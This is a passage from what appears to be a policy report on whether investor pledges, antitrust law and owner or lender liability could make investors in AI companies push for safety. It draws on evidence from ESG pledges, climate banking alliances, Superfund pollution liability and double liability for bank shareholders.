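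In the United States, even signatories' reports were a poor guide to what they held. Signatories that reported considering ESG issues for all their shares had portfolios with no better ESG scores than those of non-signatories. Signatories that reported no use of ESG issues scored 0.26 standard deviations worse than non-signatories. These lower-scoring signatories tended to have joined late, after poor returns, and to manage money for the general public.

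Signing seems to have helped American institutions attract more money from clients, but institutions elsewhere saw no such benefit. *Analyzing Active Fund Managers' Commitment to ESG* (Kim and Yoon, 2023) also found a large inflow after signing, among American mutual funds whose managers choose the shares. ThinkAdvisor's *How Committed to ESG Are Asset Managers Really* (2020) reports that the first draft of Kim and Yoon's paper put the inflow at 4.3% a quarter for six quarters, or more than $250 million for a $1 billion fund. A 2021 version reported no average improvement in the funds' ESG scores and no sign that the funds were buying better-rated shares or selling worse ones. The study of institutions and Kim and Yoon's study cover many of the same investors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

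Legal doubt may be another reason for the American results. American regulators have changed their minds several times about whether managers of other people's money may consider ESG issues. In Britain, the Law Commission clarified in 2013 that they may, and British signatories then improved relative to British non-signatories. One legal change in one country proves little, but it suggests that a pledge works better when the law clearly allows investors to keep it.

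Only some of this carries over to venture capital. A mutual fund can quickly improve its score by trading shares, but a venture fund with thirty start-ups cannot easily sell its stakes. Signing an AI charter could therefore change only its new investments and how it treats the companies it already holds. It has far more influence over those companies than a mutual fund has over a listed one, so it could achieve more if it tried. But many American PRI signatories ignored their pledge even though signatories publish annual reports and many of their shareholdings are public. Signatories of the AI charters disclose much less.

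The commercial motive for signing a pledge probably also applies to venture firms that are struggling to raise money. A firm that already turns backers away has little to gain from signing, and some founders treated the Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) list as a reason to avoid the firms on it.

Even with good data, a similar study of the RIL commitments would be difficult because so few firms signed. To reliably detect an effect of 14% of a standard deviation in a simple comparison, researchers would need about 800 firms in each group. RIL had 35 investors at launch. With 35 firms in each group, the effect would have to be nearly five times as large to be detected reliably. A null result would therefore not rule out the modest improvement seen among PRI signatories abroad. Measuring the same firms repeatedly would help, but probably not enough.

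### The Equator Principles

Ten banks adopted the Equator Principles in 2003 for loans to large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. A member bank sorts projects by how much environmental and social harm they could do. For the riskiest, the borrower must assess the harm, consult people who live nearby and let an independent expert review its plans. The borrower then promises in the loan contract to follow a plan for reducing the harm. Members agree not to lend to a borrower that will not or cannot comply.

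A court can enforce that promise because it is part of the contract. The bank usually pays out a project loan in instalments, so it can also stop paying, which is quicker than going to court.

The effect of the Equator Principles is hard to quantify. Several banks usually lend to a large project together, and one member can insist that the whole loan meet the Principles' conditions. Some loans from non-members then improve too, so comparing members with other banks would understate the effect. The comparison could also overstate it, because the most harmful projects may borrow from banks outside the group, making members' loans look cleaner without any project having changed.

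The Equator Principles are therefore more useful as a model for an AI charter than as evidence that a charter would work. A lead investor can hold back part of a start-up's money, as a lender can with a dam. But a dam cannot move, and its owner depends on a few large lenders for years, whereas a popular start-up may find another investor within weeks. Experts also have established ways to count the families a dam would displace, but nothing as reliable for assessing the dangers of a frontier model.

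### Bank climate commitments

Banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with UN support in April 2021, and its members promised to bring their lending and investments into line with net-zero emissions by 2050. Each bank had to set targets for 2030 within 18 months of joining, and its targets had to cover all or most of nine polluting sectors within three years. It also had to publish its progress and, within four years, have an outside body validate its targets. No AI investor charter sets requirements this specific. The alliance could remove a bank that failed to report, but it had no clear penalty for one that reported honestly and missed its targets.

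*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) tested whether joining changed banks' behaviour. It used the European Central Bank's loan records, which include nearly every euro-area company that owes a bank more than €25,000. Of the 331 banking groups in the records, 34 had joined.

The banks that joined were not the cleanest. In 2018, before the alliance existed, mining (including coal, oil and gas) made up 1.39% of their worldwide lending, against 0.47% at other banks. They were also about fifteen times as large on average. A simple comparison would therefore have made the pledge look worse than it was. Sastry and colleagues instead compared changes over time:

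effect of joining = (T − U) at members − (T − U) at other banks

where T is the change in lending to the sectors a bank has targeted and U is the change in its lending to everyone else. For banks outside the alliance, T covers the same sectors. Suppose a member's lending to targeted sectors falls by 5% while its other lending grows by 1%, so that T − U is −6 points. If it is also −6 points at the other banks, the estimated effect is zero, even though the member can truthfully announce a 5% cut. In the strictest version of the test, they compared members' and other banks' loans to the same company in the same year. A company that simply wanted to borrow less would then not count as evidence of a bank's restraint.

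Joining made no measurable difference. Sastry and colleagues could rule out, with 95% confidence, that members cut lending to targeted sectors by more than 2.6% relative to other banks, or lending to mining by more than 4%. Members did not charge polluting companies higher interest, and they did not expand lending to renewable power projects faster than other banks. They do not seem to have persuaded borrowers to change either. Companies that relied on members for credit were no more likely to set an emissions target, and their measured emissions did not fall significantly.

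In an earlier version of the paper, Sastry and colleagues reported that banks with climate commitments reduced credit to the sectors they had targeted, but no more than banks without commitments. Someone who read only the signatories' own figures could easily have concluded that the pledge was working.

Members did gain from joining, as their overall ESG ratings rose by more than half a notch (a full notch is the step from AA to AAA) and their environmental scores rose by 0.77 on a 1-to-10 scale.

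The study came out only three years after the alliance began, and the first targets were for 2030, so some members might have acted later. The comparison would also miss any effect the alliance had on non-members' lending. Still, the loan records are nearly complete and the estimates are precise, so the study is the strongest available evidence that a detailed public pledge can have almost no effect in its first years.

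The study covers only banks, although venture capital firms had an alliance under the same umbrella group. A bank seldom has a seat on a borrower's board, and a large company can usually borrow from someone else. A lead investor with a board seat and a veto can put more pressure on a start-up, so the banks' failure to influence borrowers does not mean that a venture fund would fail. The result applies better to an investor that owns 0.9% of a frontier developer, because it too is one of many suppliers of money. But venture funds may have less incentive than banks to intervene, because a fund that holds up a launch may lose the one success it was counting on, while a bank that holds up a project loses some interest.

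The kinds of investors that sign may also differ. The banks with the most polluting loans tended to join their alliance. Y Combinator, however, had made about a third of the generative AI investments that Amnesty counted and seems not to have signed the RIL commitments.

### How the Net-Zero Banking Alliance lost its members

The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Some members objected to its demands from early on. In 2022 several American banks threatened to leave because they feared the legal consequences of strict targets for phasing out coal, oil and gas.

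Members began to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election on a promise of more drilling. The departures spread from the United States to Canada and beyond (ESG Dive, 2025). Some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law (Insurance Journal, *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members*, 2025).

In 2025 the alliance tried to keep its members by dropping its requirement that they align their portfolios with a 1.5°C limit on global warming, but members kept leaving, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025). On 27 August the steering group asked members to vote on whether the alliance should stop being a membership organisation and publish guidance instead, according to UNEP FI (2025), the UN environment agency's finance initiative. On 3 October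 the alliance announced that it was closing immediately. A similar alliance of asset managers had suspended its work earlier that year, shortly after BlackRock left.

Politics, legal threats and profits from lending to oil companies all pushed banks in the same direction, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. But the failed compromise suggests that by 2025 banks objected to membership itself as well as the targets. Softer targets do little to reassure a bank that fears being sued for joining.

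Closing the alliance may not have changed lending much. Singapore's three banks said they would continue their climate work, and if joining had not changed what banks did, leaving probably did not either. The bigger loss is what the alliance might have done later, since it closed more than four years before its first targets were due.

An AI charter could collapse in the same way. The RIL commitments were backed by a Commerce Secretary whose administration has since left office, and signatories can leave at any time. Most venture firms are private partnerships, so politicians have fewer ways to pressure them than to pressure a large bank. But many state pension funds are limited partners, and a state government could tell its fund to avoid firms that had signed. A safety term in a side letter or an investment contract would last longer, because it stays in force after an election unless the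 parties agree to drop it.

### When a joint pledge may count as collusion

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, even when each competitor could lawfully have done the same thing alone. A venture fund may turn down a start-up for almost any reason, but if ten funds agree not to invest in it, the start-up can accuse them of a boycott. If ten funds with stakes in rival AI companies agree to make those companies delay their products, customers can accuse the funds of restricting supply.

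Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement not to compete. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering could be dangerous, but the court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous.

In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, claiming that the three had used their shares in competing coal companies to make those companies produce less coal. The states also alleged that coal output had fallen and prices had risen in some markets between 2019 and 2022. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in August 2025, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. The judge thought the managers might have had an agreement, because they had joined climate initiatives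 at around the same time and shared a "moral imperative" to fight climate change.

Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, lists the conduct that the judge relied on: joining the initiatives, making similar public commitments, meeting the companies' managers, and voting the same way on disclosure. Signatories to an investor charter are expected to do much the same. But a judge has to assume at this stage that the states' factual claims are true, so the ruling means only that the alleged conduct would be unlawful if proved. BlackRock and State Street were still fighting the case in the spring of 2026.

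Vanguard settled in February 2026. In the Missouri Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), it denied any wrongdoing but agreed to pay $29.5 million and accept restrictions for five years. It must leave the PRI and stay out of groups that require members to make climate commitments. It may not nominate directors, try to direct a company's strategy, or threaten to sell its shares to influence a company. It can still raise board oversight and the disclosure of material risks with a company, as long as it thinks this will help long-term shareholder value.

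These restrictions cover shares in American public companies, so a similar settlement would not affect a venture fund's stake in a private start-up. If OpenAI or Anthropic went public, the restrictions would apply to any of its shares that Vanguard's American funds then bought.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has been less severe. *US SEC will not pursue charges against climate group* (Prentice and Kerber, 2026) reports that the SEC investigated a climate group's part in a 2021 shareholder vote at ExxonMobil and decided in October 2026 not to bring charges. It did warn investors about their disclosure duties. *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026) adds that large fund managers could lose the right to use the simpler disclosure form for passive shareholders over such campaigns. This risk matters to the future public shareholders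 of AI developers but hardly at all to venture firms, which expect to influence the companies they own.

### The chatbot subscribers' lawsuit

In September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Most of the alleged agreement took place in public on a single day, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on a slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies replied in support. The plaintiffs also point to a July statement by senior employees about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

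The suit is at an early stage, and public replies to an essay seem weaker evidence of an agreement than years of membership in the same climate groups. The plaintiffs will also have to show that subscribers were harmed. But the suit shows how quickly a public call for joint restraint can lead to litigation. Investors would face a similar claim if they agreed to fund only developers that slowed down. Their position could be worse, because some of the largest investors in AI developers also build AI models. An agreement among investors might therefore also be an agreement among rival developers.

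The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On their view, a venture firm acting alone could therefore insist on a slower release, and many firms could lobby together for a law that required one.

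Investors should not count on an antitrust exemption for AI developers. Amodei had asked the government to mediate safety talks between developers "or at least enable" them, but the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of the big technology companies also object. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose rules for safety talks instead. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks developers already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

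### Charter designs with less antitrust risk

The risk for an investor charter depends mainly on how many decisions it leaves to each signatory. No court has ruled on an AI investor charter, so the ratings below are inferences from the coal and chatbot cases and from general antitrust principles.

| What the signatories agree to do | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share a list of questions or test methods that each fund may use | Low | Every fund decides for itself what to ask and whether to invest |
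| Publish their own AI policies and report on whether they followed them | Low | Every fund writes its own policy, and the reports can leave out prices and planned deals |
| Require an outside safety test before investing | Medium | Start-ups face a common condition, but each fund decides what to do about the result |
| Refuse money to any company that fails the test | High | Competing funds jointly shut a company out |
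| Make the companies they own delay or limit their products | Highest | Customers get less, which is the harm alleged in both lawsuits |

The Reframe toolkit and the guidance that replaced the banking alliance carry little legal risk. RIL's promise to "encourage" and "consult" is also fairly safe legally because it leaves nearly everything to the signatory, but that vagueness makes it a weak safety measure.

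A charter's effect also depends on how much of the funding market it covers. RIL's original 35 investors did not include most of the largest AI funders, so they could hardly have cut off a start-up's funding. A charter whose signatories supplied nine-tenths of all venture funding could do so, but a boycott claim would then be much stronger. A voluntary charter therefore becomes legally riskier as it leaves rejected companies with fewer other investors. A safety duty in legislation largely avoids this problem, because investors who each obey the law have not made an agreement with one another.

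Contracts between a single fund and a single start-up also carry less antitrust risk than a charter, since the two are not competitors. Funds that invest in the same round have to agree on its terms, which antitrust law ordinarily accepts, so they could include a safety test among those terms. It would be riskier for them to also promise to demand the same test in every other deal. A limited partner such as a pension fund can refuse on its own to back venture firms that skip safety tests, but twenty that agree to refuse together could also be accused of a boycott.

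## What happened when owners and lenders were made liable for harm

A law that makes investors pay for harm avoids the antitrust risk of a joint pledge, but it may not make companies any safer. In Shavell's model, liability gives a financier who can control the company a reason to insist on precautions, but in Pitchford's it can lead to more accidents. Nobody has tested either model on AI investors, though economists have tested them on American polluters and banks. Courts and legislatures changed who paid for harm in some places and not in others, so economists could compare those affected with similar companies elsewhere, as in the research on investor pledges.

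### Parent companies and toxic waste

The main American law on contaminated land, usually called Superfund, dates from 1980. It lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clean up a toxic site and bill the site's "owners or operators". The bill averages $43 million but can be far larger. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco, but both went bankrupt and the agency recovered only a fraction.

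When a subsidiary cannot pay to clean up its pollution, the EPA can try to collect the costs from its parent company. Until 1998, the parent's liability depended on where the plant was, because regional appeals courts read the law differently. In regions with about half the plants, a parent could owe the clean-up costs if it controlled the subsidiary, and in some of those regions if it merely had the power to. Elsewhere, the EPA had to show that the parent had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the broader tests. Since then, a parent has owed clean-up costs only if it abused the corporate form or ran the polluting site itself. Choosing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget do not count as running the site.

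Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this decision as a natural experiment. They followed the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, and compared regions where parents had gained protection with regions where the narrow rule already applied. Their main test compares plants with the same parent and adjusts for national trends in each chemical, so a badly run parent or a change in demand for one chemical could not explain the result. In the five years after the ruling, releases into the ground rose 5% to 9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. The rise was about 17% where the parent was a listed company.

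The plants did not produce more or hire more people, but they did less to prevent pollution. Changes to the production process that reduce pollution, such as better equipment, became about a sixth less common, while cheaper steps, such as better record-keeping, remained as common as before. The extra pollution came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, which are the ones most likely to leave a parent with the clean-up costs. This fits the judgment-proof problem. Shareholders also seem to have valued the protection, because shares in the most exposed parents gained about 1% relative to other parents in the days after the Supreme Court heard the case.

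The main threat to this conclusion is that some other change in the same regions around 1998 could explain the increase. A local economic boom, for example, should also have raised pollution at plants without a parent company, but those plants showed no increase. Releases into air and water, which are not the focus of Superfund enforcement, did not change measurably either.

The size of the increase is less certain, because it depends on the statistical method. Nearly 85% of the observations show no ground pollution. Since zero has no logarithm, Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. On that scale, a plant's rise from zero to ten pounds counts more than three times as much as a rise from 10,000 to 20,000. Other economists reran the simplest version of the test on the same data with Poisson regression, which estimates the change in average pounds. They estimated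 a 5% fall, with a 95% confidence interval from about −27% to +25%.

That interval includes the original result, so the new estimate does not refute it. Capponi and Qu (2025) also show in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance* that Poisson regression can be far from the best choice for data with many zeros and very uneven variation, although none of their examples is about pollution. The fall in prevention is stronger evidence because it comes from a yes-or-no record of whether a plant took a particular step, so the dispute over logarithms does not affect it.

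### Lenders and the Fleet Factors ruling

Superfund exempted lenders that held a contaminated site as security for a loan, provided they did not take part in managing it. The law did not define taking part. As Bellon (2021) recounts in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, a Pennsylvania court decided in 1985 that a lender was exempt if it stayed out of day-to-day production. But in 1990, in *United States v. Fleet Factors*, the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia held that a lender could owe clean-up costs if its role in the borrower's finances gave it the "capacity to influence" how the borrower handled hazardous waste, even if it never used that influence.

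Suppose a bank lends $5 million against a factory, and the contract lets it inspect the site and approve any change of waste contractor. After Fleet Factors, a court could treat those rights as a capacity to influence how the factory handled its waste, and make the bank pay for the clean-up. Clean-ups cost $25 million to $30 million on average in the mid-1990s. A bank that lent the same amount without asking about waste would have had a better defence. The ruling gave lenders a good reason to check a site before lending, when they could still refuse the loan, but also a reason to give up the rights they would need to supervise it afterwards.

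The prospect of liability alarmed lenders. Mondaq's *Managing Lender Liability* quotes a warning from a petition to the Supreme Court that helping a borrower in financial trouble "will seldom be worth the risk of cleanup liability". The court declined to hear the case. American Banker's *Environmental Risk Real to Mortgage Banks* reported on a survey of 30 large commercial mortgage firms, in which 87% said that fear of environmental risk had delayed deals, and 40% had pulled out of deals at the last moment. The sample was small, and the company that ran the survey sold environmental insurance.

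A larger survey found less disruption. The Small Business Administration's *The Impact of Environmental Liability on Access to Capital for Small Business* (1996) covers 1,322 small firms. More than one in ten of the loan applicants said environmental liability had made it harder to get money. Riskier firms were more likely to be turned away by at least one lender, but on the whole they were about as likely as other firms to end up with the full amount they wanted, with manufacturers an exception. The survey could not show whether riskier firms paid more for their loans.

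Of the firms that reported a problem, 22% blamed the cost of environmental inspections that banks had demanded, so some lenders were checking sites. These firms also made more use of supplier credit, leasing and venture capital. A safety duty on one kind of financier may therefore lead some companies to use another kind.

The EPA tried to reassure lenders with a rule in 1992, but a court struck it down in 1994 because the agency had exceeded its authority, according to McLane's *Federal Law Clarification of Lender Liability*. Congress acted in 1996, through an amendment that *CERCLA's New Safe Harbors for Banks, Lenders, and Fiduciaries* (Buzbee, 1996) describes as buried in a spending act several thousand pages long. The amendment says that "merely having the capacity to influence" a site does not count as taking part in its management. It also lists things a lender may do without losing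 its exemption from liability, including inspecting the site, putting environmental terms in the loan contract and requiring the borrower to deal with a leak. The lender loses the exemption if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance.

### How borrowers behaved after the 1996 exemption

The amendment made the biggest difference in the three states that Fleet Factors had covered, so Bellon compared 250 plants there with about 3,150 elsewhere between 1992 and 1999. Releases that Superfund covers rose by about 13% at plants in the three states relative to plants elsewhere. If Pitchford's effect had dominated, those releases should have fallen, because the amendment reduced lenders' liability. The amendment also raised a plant's chance of breaking a hazardous waste rule in a given year by 2.5 percentage points, compared with an average of about 12%.

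A later version, also titled *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), again finds more pollution and estimates that investment in pollution control fell by 14.7%. The 2021 version estimated a 36.6% fall in process-related pollution control. Both versions find a fall, but such a large revision is a reason not to rely on the exact figure. The effects on production and jobs were small.

Because the 250 plants are in three neighbouring states, a regional change could easily be mistaken for an effect of the law. Air pollution at the same plants did not rise, so a general boom is unlikely to explain the increase. The Bestfoods decision is harder to rule out, because it also reduced parent companies' liability in these states and came in 1998, before the study period ended. It could explain some of the later increase, but pollution had already started to rise in 1996 and 1997.

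The study suggests that liability gave lenders a reason to press for cleaner plants, and that this outweighed any harm from discouraging supervision. After 1996 lenders could inspect and advise borrowers without fear of liability, but they also had less to lose from pollution, and borrowers polluted more. A safety duty that does nothing except protect investors who monitor would probably have the same weakness, because an investor that loses nothing by not monitoring has little reason to pay for an inspection.

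Bellon's study is a weaker test of Pitchford's model than it seems, because the model assumes that an accident takes everything the owner has. The average plant in the study's sample had about 590 workers, and the average firm was not close to bankruptcy, so most of these borrowers, unlike most start-ups, could pay for an accident and still had much to lose.

How the lender charges for risk also matters. The 2026 version finds that lenders facing more liability charged more for loans, which gave borrowers a financial reason to pollute less. But *Priced Only When It Hurts* (Ongena, Qui and colleagues, 2026) found that when American banks became subject to stress tests, they charged polluting borrowers considerably more and emissions did not fall. That was a change in bank regulation rather than liability, so both results can be right. As with compulsory insurance, a higher price helps only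 if the borrower can lower it by behaving better.

The rules after Bestfoods and the 1996 amendment still penalise a parent company for running a subsidiary's waste disposal. If it sends its own employee to do so, it risks having to pay the whole clean-up bill, but it usually does not run that risk by cutting the subsidiary's environmental budget. A law that made AI investors liable only when they took part in safety decisions would discourage involvement in the same way as LoPucki's control rule.

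### Bank shareholders who had to pay twice

A rule that applies regardless of involvement avoids this problem, and the United States had one for its banks. Under "double liability", someone who held a share with a face value of $100 could owe up to another $100 if the bank failed. The money went to depositors and other creditors. Most American bank shareholders were subject to this rule until the 1930s, but some states gave shareholders of the banks they regulated ordinary limited liability.

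*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared around 4,200 state-regulated banks during the Great Depression. It paired six states that had limited liability with neighbours that had double liability, such as New Jersey with New York. The banks in each comparison were similar in size and in the same Federal Reserve district, so they had the same regional central bank. Banks with limited liability were 29% more likely to get into trouble, which meant closing permanently or temporarily, being taken over by another bank, or raising emergency capital. They were 20% more likely to close and 69% more likely to be taken over.

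Shareholders paid the extra money only after a bank had failed, so it could not have kept the bank open. The difference must therefore come from how people behaved beforehand, though it is less clear whose behaviour mattered. Shareholders with more to lose may have insisted on safer loans, and depositors may have been quicker to withdraw their money from banks whose shareholders owed them nothing extra. The banks with limited liability did not have more debt or less cash in 1928, so any extra risk was in their loans or came after the first losses.

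States also chose their own liability rules, and those with limited liability might have had weaker economies or laxer supervision. Aldunate and colleagues tested the economic explanation using national banks, which had double liability in every state. A weaker local economy should have hurt national banks in the limited-liability states too, but controlling for national banks' performance did not change the result. Bank regulation was not systematically weaker in those states either.

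Earlier research is much less consistent. Aldunate and colleagues cite one study in which limited liability was associated with more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises, including 1930, and another that found no clear relationship between 1929 and 1933. Their own result deserves more weight than either because they have better data, with records for individual banks and closely matched neighbours. But Bodenhorn, in *Double Liability at Early American Banks*, found that greater shareholder liability led banks to borrow more in proportion to their capital. This may be because creditors worry less about a bank when they can collect from its shareholders. Something similar could happen if a start-up's customers assumed that its rich investors would pay for any accident.

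Shareholder resentment and the new system of deposit insurance led to the repeal of double liability soon after the Depression. Shareholders had received the bills when many were already in financial trouble, and many had never helped run the bank. An AI liability law would face the same political pressure after its first big accident, particularly if pension funds had to pay.

### New England bankers and their wives' property

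Liability can also fall on the people who make the decisions. In 19th-century New England, a banker's creditors could take property that his wife had brought into the marriage. States then passed laws that protected her property, but only for couples who married after the law passed. Suppose two bankers each had $20,000 and each married a woman with $30,000. The one who married before the law could lose $50,000, while the one who married later could lose only his own $20,000.

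Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, compared the banks these men ran between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after the law borrowed more, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most. Men who married later were often younger, and young bankers may take more risks, but age alone would not produce that pattern.

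The study also tested whether bankers' caution kept money from useful projects. *For Richer, for Poorer*, a Cato Institute brief on the same research, describes a comparison of about 1,000 manufacturers by whether they had adopted steam power, which needed a large upfront investment. Manufacturers were more likely to use steam where there was more bank capital, but the bankers' level of liability made no difference. This is mildly reassuring for innovation, although a steam engine was a proven machine that a lender could seize and sell, unlike most of what an AI start-up spends its money on.

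The closest equivalent in venture capital would be to make the partner who sits on the start-up's board personally liable for part of the harm. A partner usually has far less money than the fund, so victims would recover little. But the partner cannot spread the risk over thirty companies as the fund's backers can, so he or she would probably ask more questions before voting for a release.

### Whether liable owners sold to people who could not pay

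Aldunate and colleagues cite seven studies and conclude that the evidence does not support critics' worry that shareholder liability leads rich owners to sell their shares to people with nothing to lose. Such sales should have been visible in bank shares, since anybody with money would have wanted to sell before a failure. Bodenhorn found that double liability went with more concentrated shareholdings and made little difference to how easily people could trade the shares. Concentrated ownership is hard to reconcile with a mass sale to small shareholders, though it does not prove that the owners were rich.

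From 1913, shareholders who sold their stock in the 60 days before a national bank failed also had to pay if the buyer could not. A similar rule for AI would need a much longer period, because a model can cause harm years after an investor sells its stake.

Making polluted property easier to sell can increase pollution, even if the buyer is solvent. A study by Chen, listed in *Pollution* by the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous (2025), examined a 2002 law that freed buyers of industrial land from liability for old contamination. The law made it easier for owners to sell contaminated land, and ground pollution rose by an estimated 14% to 25% at the plants most affected. A venture fund is in a similar position if it can sell its shares at full price to a buyer who does not ask about safety.

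The findings on bank shares are also less reassuring for venture funds than for banks. Bank shareholders were mostly people with property, who stayed liable as long as they held the shares. A venture fund that has paid out its gains can lack the money to cover its liability even if it still holds its stake. Investors could also hold the most dangerous company in a separate fund.

### How far these results apply to AI investors

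The people who had to pay in these studies faced a kind of risk that differs from an AI investor's in several ways.

| Who is liable | How often the harm happens | What a claimant must show | Control over the company | Size of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent of a polluter | Releases every year | That the company owned or operated a toxic site; carelessness is irrelevant | At least half the votes | $43 million on average, sometimes billions |
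| Lender to a polluter | Releases every year | The same, and that the lender took part in management | Loan terms and the power not to renew | No upper limit |
| Shareholder in a failed bank | Often, in a depression | Only that the bank failed | A lot for directors, little for others | Up to the face value of the shares |
| Lead investor in an AI start-up, if a law made it liable | Often for some chatbot harms; a catastrophe has no precedent | Probably that the AI caused the harm and that the company was careless | Around 23% of the shares and a board seat | Anything from a small claim to more than the investor owns |

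Pollution and bank failures were common enough that owners could expect to pay for them. Superfund's list has over 1,300 sites, and a parent company that had paid for one clean-up knew what the next might cost. Some AI harms are also common enough to anticipate. A company that makes a chatbot for teenagers can expect some of them to talk about self-harm, and its investors can expect lawsuits if it handles those conversations badly. Investors have no similar experience of a model helping someone build a weapon.

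Claimants in these studies also had an easier task than most victims of AI will have. A bank's creditors only had to show that it had failed. The EPA could test the soil and did not have to prove carelessness. Someone who blames a chatbot for a suicide has to separate its influence from everything else in the person's life. If only one victim in five can prove a case, a company that does $100 million of harm expects to pay $20 million, and its investors will care correspondingly less about safety. Making investors liable does not make harm easier to prove, so it could affect AI companies much less than it affected polluters, even with an equally strict rule.

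A parent company can order a subsidiary to install a filter, which a lead investor cannot do. Lenders are the better comparison because they also could not give orders and relied on contract terms and the threat to withhold money. Bellon found the largest effects at firms that already had a lot of debt and could not easily replace their lenders. A start-up running out of money is in much the same position, but a popular frontier developer is not.

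The result that applies best to AI is that financiers with influence do less about a known danger once the law no longer makes them pay for the harm. Studies found this after two separate changes in the law. They share some data and methods but concern different financiers, and the New England bankers behaved in a similar way. It is reasonable to expect the same of a lead investor in a small AI company whose likely harms are familiar and whose precautions are known, such as age checks or tests for dangerous advice. The evidence supports the direction of the effect but not its size. All the pollution studies also measured what happened when liability was removed, and investors might respond more slowly when it is imposed.

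Liability also appears to restrict finance less than feared, at least for established businesses. Most of the risky small firms in the 1996 survey still got their loans, and neither steam power nor factory output suffered much. Young companies with no profits or collateral could be hit harder.

Double liability would be simple to apply to venture capital. A fund that paid $20 million for its shares could owe at most another $20 million, which it could insure against or set aside. The law would have to base this limit on the price paid, because the face value of a start-up's shares is usually a tiny fraction of a cent. But the rule probably worked better for banks than it would for start-ups. A bank shareholder who hoped for a few extra dollars on a $100 share had good reason to avoid raising the chance of owing another $100 by five percentage points, which would cost $5 on average.

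A venture fund hopes for much more. In the earlier example, the bold plan was worth $50 million more than the cautious one but carried a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm. A fund that owned a quarter of the company would gain $12.5 million on average from the bold plan, and double liability would cost it only $0.2 million (1% of $20 million). The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* describes triple liability, as well as a Californian rule that divided all the unpaid debt among shareholders in proportion to their holdings, much as Hansmann and Kraakman propose. Under the Californian rule, the fund's share of the harm would be $2.5 billion, or $25 million on average, so the cautious plan would be better for the fund.

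That works only if the fund has $2.5 billion. If it has $500 million, it can lose at most $500 million. A 1% chance of that loss costs it $5 million on average, so it still gains from the bold plan. Its partners might be more cautious than this calculation suggests, since they would also lose their firm. But none of these studies tested liability for a harm that would ruin everyone who had to pay for it, and they give little reason to think that the threat of liability would be enough to deter harm on that scale.

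## Laws that bind investors now and proposals to extend them

Superfund and the old banking laws made some financiers pay for harm they had not directly caused. But the main AI statutes so far bind the companies that build, sell or use AI systems, and an investor has duties under them only if it does one of those things itself.

### Whom the AI statutes cover

The EU AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. The act also covers importers, distributors and some manufacturers, but not shareholders. A venture firm that screens start-ups with an AI tool is a deployer of that tool, but owning 23% of the company that developed it would not make the firm a provider. A cloud company that resells the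 models of a developer it has invested in probably has duties as a distributor, whether or not it keeps its shares.

The AI Act's fines might reach some owners. The maximum fine can depend on the worldwide turnover of the "undertaking" that broke the rules. In EU competition law, a company and an owner with decisive influence over it count as one undertaking. Goldman Sachs was therefore held jointly liable for a cartel fine imposed on a cable maker that one of its funds had controlled. No court has decided whether the AI Act works the same way, and an investor with one board seat would have far less than decisive influence.

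From December 2026, a separate EU directive will make it easier to claim compensation for defective AI software, Axios reports. Those claims are mainly against the manufacturer or, if it is outside the EU, its importer or representative.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, and the state attorney general can seek civil penalties from those that break it, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Under the act, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for catastrophic risks, fall on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates have annual revenue of more than $500 million. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control.

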